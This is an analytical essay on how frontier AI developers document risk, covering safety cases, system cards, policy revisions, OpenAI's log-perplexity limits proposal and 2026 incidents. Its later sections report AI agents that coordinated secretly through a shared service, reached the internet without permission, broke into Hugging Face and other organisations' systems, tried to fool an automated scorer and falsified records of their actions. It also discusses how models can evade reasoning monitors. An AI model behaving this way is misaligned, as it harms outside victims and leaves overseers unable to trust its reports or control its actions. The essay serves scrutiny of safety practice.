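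OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face attack. On 28 September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

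The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which training must stop. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and pause a run automatically when monitoring detects a serious problem. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

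By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases among other new processes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also describes reviews across research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The argument that the model is safe also changes as it progresses. During training, when OpenAI knows less about a model's tendencies, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Once people use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI wrote that these requirements slow releases and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

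The November post describes how OpenAI makes decisions, but an outsider would need the safety cases to check the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, comes closer to letting readers do this. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals that nobody intended) consists of eight claims, several supported by narrower ones, and a list of limitations.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have undetected, severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its low estimate of this risk therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent. Part of the evidence for that comes from the company's tests of its models' behaviour, but Anthropic acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Because Anthropic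 sets out its reasoning, readers can dispute a particular step, which they can't do with a bare test score. However, Anthropic gives probabilities in words such as "unlikely", so readers who agree with every step may still disagree about how much danger remains.

### The developer as judge

The greatest weakness of these documents is that the developer designs the tests, interprets the results and benefits from a favourable conclusion. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of policies, lists who reviews the serious cases: Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, safety councils at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's leadership and board committee. Some of these bodies are separate from the staff who build the models, but all are part of the companies' own governance.

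Self-assessment is most troublesome when formal tests stop being informative. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post about the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, argues that the tests Anthropic used to rule out its next autonomy threshold were close to saturation. Anthropic's judgement then depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and on qualitative impressions. The survey is evidence, because staff who use a model every day know it well, but 16 colleagues who may share assumptions and interests are a poor substitute for an independent test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

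Anthropic's main reply is that outside experts' findings contribute to its risk decisions, and METR has also reviewed some of its risk reports. Anthropic has also published conclusions that don't suit it. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Such admissions make the documents less likely to be mere advertising, but they can't show what a reviewer with less at stake would have decided.

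### Different tests and different thresholds

Competing developers answer different questions in their system cards. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. The system cards in their collection average about 30,700 words, and Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had noted a similar contrast in *Claude Opus 4.5* in late 2025. Google had published a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, while Anthropic had published about 150 pages on Opus 4.5. Both companies mentioned tests that had taught them a lot but withheld the results.

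Even long system cards may not let readers compare models. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The difference may lie in the models themselves or in the developers' tests, effort and definitions. Anthropic did not judge Opus 5.5 by OpenAI's threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the model would have met it. OpenAI also calls Astra its most aligned model, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 has the best scores to date on Anthropic's own behavioural audit. Both claims can be true, so they do not show which model is better aligned.

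Campsie and colleagues grant that a test used by only one company is not necessarily bad, since developers often create new tests because the old ones miss the risks they care about. Adding a few shared tests to the companies' own would preserve that benefit. A common system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's restrictions, would help with part of the problem, and OpenAI says it is working on one with industry partners.

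### Changing the policy

Thresholds are useful to outsiders only if the developer keeps to them, and a developer can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's RSP had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which give outsiders more information.

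The argument for the change is that if one company pauses while an equally capable rival continues, the pause does little good and the company loses influence over how the technology develops. But if every leading developer adopts the same rule and none has a clear lead, none has to pause. Developers can still choose to stop, as OpenAI did in 2026, but outsiders can no longer use the policy to predict when Anthropic will stop.

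A smaller revision changed CB-2, the threshold that Opus 5.5 did not reach. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, CB-2 previously described a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In version 3.3, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but on a plain reading the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model could greatly speed up a competent team without being able to replace the best specialist in the field. The change matters for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2 because of its limited ability to replace experts.

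Anthropic defends revisions in general by arguing that models and their uses change, so its methods of assessing risk must change too. This is persuasive about tests, which quickly become outdated, but less so about how much danger is acceptable, which should not depend on how capable the newest model is. Disclosing changes helps readers tell whether a developer has revised its tests or the level of danger it accepts. The August Risk Report has a section on changes to the RSP, including the CB-2 threshold, and OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card. OpenAI also announced in August, while still assessing Astra, that it planned to update its Preparedness Framework.

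### An outside scoring of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers in late 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so that others could check their judgements.

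Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
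| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what is public | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is more damaging to the companies than the low scores themselves, because it is based on commitments their competitors have already made. Aviation had decades to refine its methods, and Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI, but the field's youth does not explain why a company lags behind its peers. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could copy arrangements from other industries without solving any new scientific problem. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

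The top score was lower in risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, than in any other area. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain, but it often leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

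The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little. It is much clearer that no company came close to the peer ceiling, since even Anthropic was 20 points below it.

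## Internal measures of the pace of development

System cards and risk reports describe models at one moment, usually close to a release. Developers also track how quickly their models improve from one to the next, but they have mostly kept those measurements private. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's base models (those with pretraining but no post-training) since GPT-3.5. He wanted other developers to publish the same measure and agree on limits based on it. He acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify the disclosure.

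### How log-perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure log-perplexity, a developer runs the model through text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. Perplexity is e^L, and e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities.

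Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10% to the four correct tokens in a short text. Its log-perplexity is 0.83 and its typical probability is 44%, well below the ordinary average of 58%. The 10% token accounts for more than two thirds of the total error, so a model lowers its log-perplexity most by avoiding confident mistakes.

Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor, which is mathematically the same as a predictor. Compression software can give likely tokens shorter codes than unlikely ones, so a better predictor needs fewer bits to store a file. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 would make the compressed file about 16% smaller.

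The table's conversions of the published values assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for cross-entropy loss (another name for the same quantity). With base-2 logarithms, the typical probabilities for 0.99 and 0.76 would be 50% and 59%.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
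| OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% |

An increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect multiplies over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text about three million (e^15) times as much probability as a model at 0.91. A small change in the average can therefore reflect a much better grasp of long passages, though it does not make the model three million times as useful.

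### What OpenAI's curve showed

OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years. Commenting on the chart, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

Benchmark scores had not shown this. GPT-5 came out during the flat period and scores far above the first version of GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From that gain alone, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had built a much better base model or had got much better performance from a similar one.

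Log-perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and dropped steeply during 2026. Thezvi sees a huge gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. The chart thus gave outsiders some information about a model they could not yet test. The best score on Epoch's index had been rising fairly steadily since late 2024, so it gave little sign that the source of progress had changed.

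Pachocki argues that the fall in log-perplexity brought new capabilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving long-standing questions one after another.

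This sequence is striking, but it does not establish that lower log-perplexity caused the mathematical results, because, as thezvi notes, almost everything about the models was improving over the same period. A better test would be to give several base models with different log-perplexities the same post-training and compare the results. Results from smaller models give Pachocki's view some support, because their perplexity predicts their performance on multiple-choice tasks better than their size or training computation does.

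Even a strong relationship would not predict which capability comes next. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The curve is therefore more useful for deciding when to look for new dangers than which ones to look for.

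### Tokenizers and Microsoft's figure

Comparing log-perplexity across developers is difficult because their models use different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. The score is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can reduce perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size.

Imagine that two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total error of 200. One tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model's log-perplexity is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00, although neither is better at predicting the file. Dividing by the length of the file in bytes removes the difference:

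bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.29.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, it switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary about twice as large, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut the test data into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The models could therefore have improved somewhat while the curve was flat. The new tokenizer is a poor explanation for the fall in 2026, though, because it was introduced two years earlier.

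Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the data. They apply only to the base models, so Microsoft's finished product could still be much better or worse than Sol, depending on post-training.

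Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case. He suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte and would also need different test sets. Bits per byte would solve the tokenizer problem, but developers would still have to agree on what text to use and who should hold it. Until then, each developer could publish its own curve. Thezvi argues that the change between models in one family matters most at first, and that change is visible even when absolute values are not comparable.

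### The test data

OpenAI's test data is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, explains in an account of how OpenAI built GPT-4.5 that the company uses private code because it is unlikely to appear in the training data. This avoids the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders cannot inspect the code or repeat the measurement.

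Code also covers only part of what models do. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticised the common practice of reporting perplexity on a single body of text, because any such text mixes different kinds of language. Its benchmark measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains. A developer that added more code to its training data could improve its score on OpenAI's measure without its models getting any better at biology or persuasion. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki accepted that a score on code is weak evidence of how capable early models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 were overall.

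OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi thinks this is possible but doubtful. If OpenAI tested every model on the same code, an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect all of them, so the differences between models should be more reliable than the individual values.

Repeated use of one test set can also distort the results, even if the model never sees the code in it. OpenAI calls this set its main dataset, and its researchers may have preferred training methods that happened to do well on it. Publishing curves for several kinds of text, including some that OpenAI had not used to guide its research, would show whether the fall in 2026 was general.

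### Gains outside pretraining and the unknown floor

Log-perplexity does not capture anything that a developer adds after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its log-perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Anyone who followed only log-perplexity between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have missed most of the progress in reasoning models.

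Pachocki answers that pretraining creates abilities and later training mainly brings them out. On this view, a better base model gives every post-training method more ability to bring out. This is plausible, but the distinction is not sharp, and he accepts that new methods can blur it. A developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning might add skills that pretraining alone did not create.

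Log-perplexity also has a minimum, because no model can predict everything a programmer will type. Nobody knows this minimum for OpenAI's code, which makes progress hard to judge. If it is 0.40, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the error that better models could remove. If it is 0.65, the same fall removed 58%. As models approach the minimum, the curve will seem to flatten, although each small gain may represent a larger increase in intelligence. A future flat stretch could therefore mean either that pretraining had stalled, as it apparently did after GPT-4, or that little predictable error was left.

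### The link to danger

A lower log-perplexity does not show that a model can build a weapon or is likely to misbehave. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that it does not prove the model's statements are accurate either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that predicts text well also predicts the mistakes people commonly write.

OpenAI had published evidence of one link to safety 12 days before Pachocki's post. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), of which he is a co-author, examined what makes it harder to detect harmful behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The researchers used two indirect measures:

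- how well a model reasons without writing anything down;
- how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

Base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out the steps. A model that can work out a difficult plan internally may not leave a monitor anything to read. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give models more control over their written reasoning, making it easier to leave out incriminating steps. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

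This is a better safety argument for tracking log-perplexity than the list of past capabilities, because it concerns a specific safeguard that weakens as log-perplexity falls. OpenAI has relied on this kind of monitoring in its safety cases. Its finding that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol is also consistent with the argument, although the difference may come more from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. But the research does not establish a value at which monitoring stops working, which a developer would need in order to choose a limit.

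### The proposed common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a sufficient advance, which is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. An industry standard would set the first limit and state what developers must achieve before passing it, and further limits could follow. He also wanted shared standards for testing such models and for having critics attack the safety cases before anyone uses the models.

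He considers the matter urgent because better models can help researchers find ways to build still better ones. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

Log-perplexity has practical advantages as a basis for a limit. Developers can measure it on checkpoints during pretraining, before they have a finished model to test for capabilities. They may also be able to forecast it from much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could learn that a planned run would cross the limit before paying for it. A limit on log-perplexity would also count improvements in method, whether people or AI systems had made them. A limit on computation would miss these improvements, because they allow a developer to build a better model with the same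 hardware.

The proposed limit would also be easy to evade if it relied on one test set. A developer could keep its score on the agreed code high (that is, poor) by leaving similar code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program afterwards. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining computation for reinforcement learning. "Other measurements" are therefore essential to the proposal. A workable agreement would need tests of the finished model, several sets of test data that developers could not see, and someone outside the companies to check the results.

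The proposal also leaves the most difficult decisions open. According to PYMNTS, Pachocki named no first limit and no date. He gave an example of the monitoring advance he had in mind, but no test for whether a developer had achieved it. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 would be an obvious starting point, since he expects new capabilities to appear there and developers' methods for auditing alignment to weaken further. A safe limit would have to be somewhat above that range, because nobody knows exactly where the new capabilities will appear.

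Microsoft supported OpenAI's transparency and called it a step towards coordination on pacing, but Suleyman's statement did not commit the company to a limit. Anthropic had published no comparable curve when thezvi wrote, and he thought securities law might be one reason.

### AI's share of AI research

Pachocki's warning about 2027 depends on how much research AI systems can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this, but the two companies count different things.

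In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. At this level of automation, Claude takes the leading role but people still supervise the work. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how Claude models rate Claude's work.

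The increase is large, but a measure with a cut-off can exaggerate a change in ability. Suppose Claude's independence across tasks follows a bell curve, and 1% of tasks are initially above the level that counts as leading. If the whole curve moves up at a steady rate and the share reaches 26% after six months, it would have been about 7% after three months and would be about 85% after a year. The share would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though Claude improved at a constant rate. Anthropic's two figures are good evidence that Claude took on much more responsibility, but they do not show that its ability grew 26-fold.

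Anthropic had reported a different figure in *When AI builds itself* in June. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share is easier to count than leadership, but it doesn't show who decided what to build, who reviewed the result or whether the code was useful. It can also rise without any reduction in human work. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%, and some of those 400 lines may be for tools that nobody would otherwise have made.

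On 6 September, OpenAI stated that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports the limits that OpenAI gave alongside the claim. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. Research planning made up a minimal share of the work they handed over. Among successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

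Those four to eight hours are the agents' working time, while the "few days" in the definition are a researcher's. The figures are consistent because an agent could finish several days of human work in an afternoon. But the interventions make the automation less impressive. Each one might be a one-minute correction or the idea that made the task succeed, and a count of interventions does not distinguish between them.

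OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That means agents accounted for about 76% of all workdays. This share can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI's ratio measures the amount of machine work, including any that researchers later throw away, while Anthropic's index estimates who leads the work.

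| Published figure | What it measures | How it could rise without faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Many tasks just below the cut-off cross it together |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Claude writes extra code of little value |
| OpenAI, 3.1 to 1 | Agent-workdays for each human workday | Researchers run more agents on the same problem |
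| OpenAI, research intern | Whether a system can do well-defined tasks of a few days | OpenAI chooses tasks that suit its agents |

None of these figures can be converted directly into a speed-up. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

For a share of 26%, the speed-up is only 1.35. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of researchers' time and AI now does 80% of the writing. This saves 24% of their time, for a speed-up of about 1.3. The actual effect could be smaller, because people must check the work, or larger, because agents can try ideas that nobody had time for.

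Log-perplexity comes closer to measuring the outcome. If AI were making pretraining research much faster, the curve should fall more steeply. It did in 2026. According to Free Press Journal, however, OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computation and only partly to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, because a larger training run and a better method can produce the same fall in log-perplexity. To separate the two effects, they would need to know how much computation each model used, which OpenAI began withholding with GPT-4. A second curve, plotting the log-perplexity that OpenAI's newest methods achieve with a fixed amount of computation, would show how fast the methods were improving. Outsiders would still need records of who proposed and tested each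 improvement to tell how much AI had contributed.

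## Incidents and internal use before release

An agent that helps with AI research needs access to the developer's code and experiments, and often to the training systems. With that access, a model can do serious damage before it is released. Delaney and colleagues add that staff may work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters, which makes misuse easier. Sabotage of later models could be especially hard to notice, because a model that writes training data for its successor could pass on a flaw that grows over several generations.

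METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before they use a model widely inside the company. This is sensible, but the tests are also risky. To find out the most a model can do, developers run cybersecurity evaluations with its refusals and filters reduced or turned off, so only the sandbox and monitoring keep it from reaching the internet. In 2026, that isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

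### What developers could disclose about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about models that do "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models.

| Category | Example questions | Case for disclosure | Case against |
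|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far do internal models exceed public ones in areas such as hacking? | Outsiders can see a jump in capability before release | Competitors learn the developer's strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does an expert review? | Outsiders can estimate how much damage a failure could do | Competitors learn how the developer works, and weak oversight may attract regulators |
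| Safeguards | How does the developer monitor its models? Has it tested whether they can fool the monitors? | Outside experts can look for weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to evade the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? What happens after worrying behaviour? | Outsiders can hold the developer to its own rules | Companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to report, or point to competitors with weaker rules |

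Charnock and colleagues answer most of the objections by proposing short public summaries, with the details going only to regulators and trusted outside experts. This protects trade secrets and security well, but it gives less protection to a company with poor practices to hide, because a regulator who reads the details may act on them. They accept this, but argue that a company gains from finding its weaknesses early. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

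The case for publishing internal benchmark scores is weaker. One of the two tests that Charnock and colleagues suggest is SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI no longer recommends because so many of its tasks are broken. They also leave benchmark scores out of the four disclosures that they would put first:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the capabilities of internal models broadly differ from those of public ones;
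- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

One proposal is for developers to report on their internal use of models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. These reports would cover models that are never released, including the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Adding a section to each system card would be less work, but developers publish system cards only when they release a model.

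### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to reveal the attack, on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, but did not know which model was responsible.

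OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to investigate, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

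OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, although "pre-release" had suggested otherwise. The prototype did most of the damage, and system cards for released models would not have covered it, however thorough they were.

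On 26 August, OpenAI published a much longer account in a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered how to communicate through a shared internal service, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and took part anyway.

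METR also concluded from its investigation that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July, OpenAI had said they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) described the same motive. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without completing the tasks. But they wrongly expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained each string, so they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate.

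OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, but still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would help against theft but would not stop an agent from trying to deceive a grader. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a concern for any developer that relies on such records to monitor its models.

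### What no score could have shown

The research prototype had no public scores. Its ExploitGym score would not have revealed the attack either, because the agents' efforts, according to OpenAI, did not improve their results. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The score counts each unsolved task as a failure, whether the agent gave up or attacked another company. If the agents had submitted the strings they had worked out, their score would have risen, and the increase would have looked like progress in hacking ability.

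Nor could a score have shown how OpenAI handled the early warnings. OpenAI disclosed the following sequence:

- **May.** Agents in training began leaving messages for one another on 12 May and had gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May. Around then, an internal team noticed both problems.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.
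- **4–7 July.** The agents' heavy use of the shared service caused it to fail. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access, took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July.** Agents built a new message board and again reached the internet. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began three days later.

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) therefore treats the incident partly as a failure to act on available information. That is a fair reading, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

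OpenAI also found part of the cause in training. During one run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. These qualities are useful in a research assistant, but they made the attack more effective.

Outsiders have less reason to trust the account of the missed warnings than the account of the attack. METR concentrated on 7–13 July, and its agreed scope excluded both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response. OpenAI's admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more credible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the list is complete. The evidence on the attack is also limited, because METR had about 1,300 long transcripts to study and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were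 often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to its causes in training.

The incident also exposes two weaknesses in the proposal for 90-day reports. The prototype was being tested and may not have been doing any privileged work, so the proposal's definition might have excluded it. A report written in early July could easily have omitted the message board, because the people handling incidents did not know about it. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, since others could later check their written claims against new evidence. Such checks may discourage a company from lying, but they do not help with problems that its staff fail to notice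 or pass on.

Some of the proposed disclosures could still have helped. If OpenAI had published in advance a plan for responding to worrying behaviour, outsiders could have compared the decision of 27 June with it. Having to write the plan might also have led staff to agree on when a test must stop.

### How long other incidents stayed private

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 records of its own tests. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident from January, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system.

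SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review had missed a separate batch of records. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million records, about 3,400 times as many as before, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it found no further cases. Anthropic says it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox in these incidents.

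The table compares the delays in these and other cases, including one involving an online portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Approximate delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3 days | The victim |
| OpenAI's responsibility for that attack | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days | The developer |
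| First message board among OpenAI's agents | 12 May | 5 August | 12 weeks | The developer |
| OpenAI agents' access to a Medicare portal | June | September | 3 months | The developer, to the government |
| Incident during a Google test | May | September | 4 months | The press, before Google confirmed it |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | 8 months | The developer |

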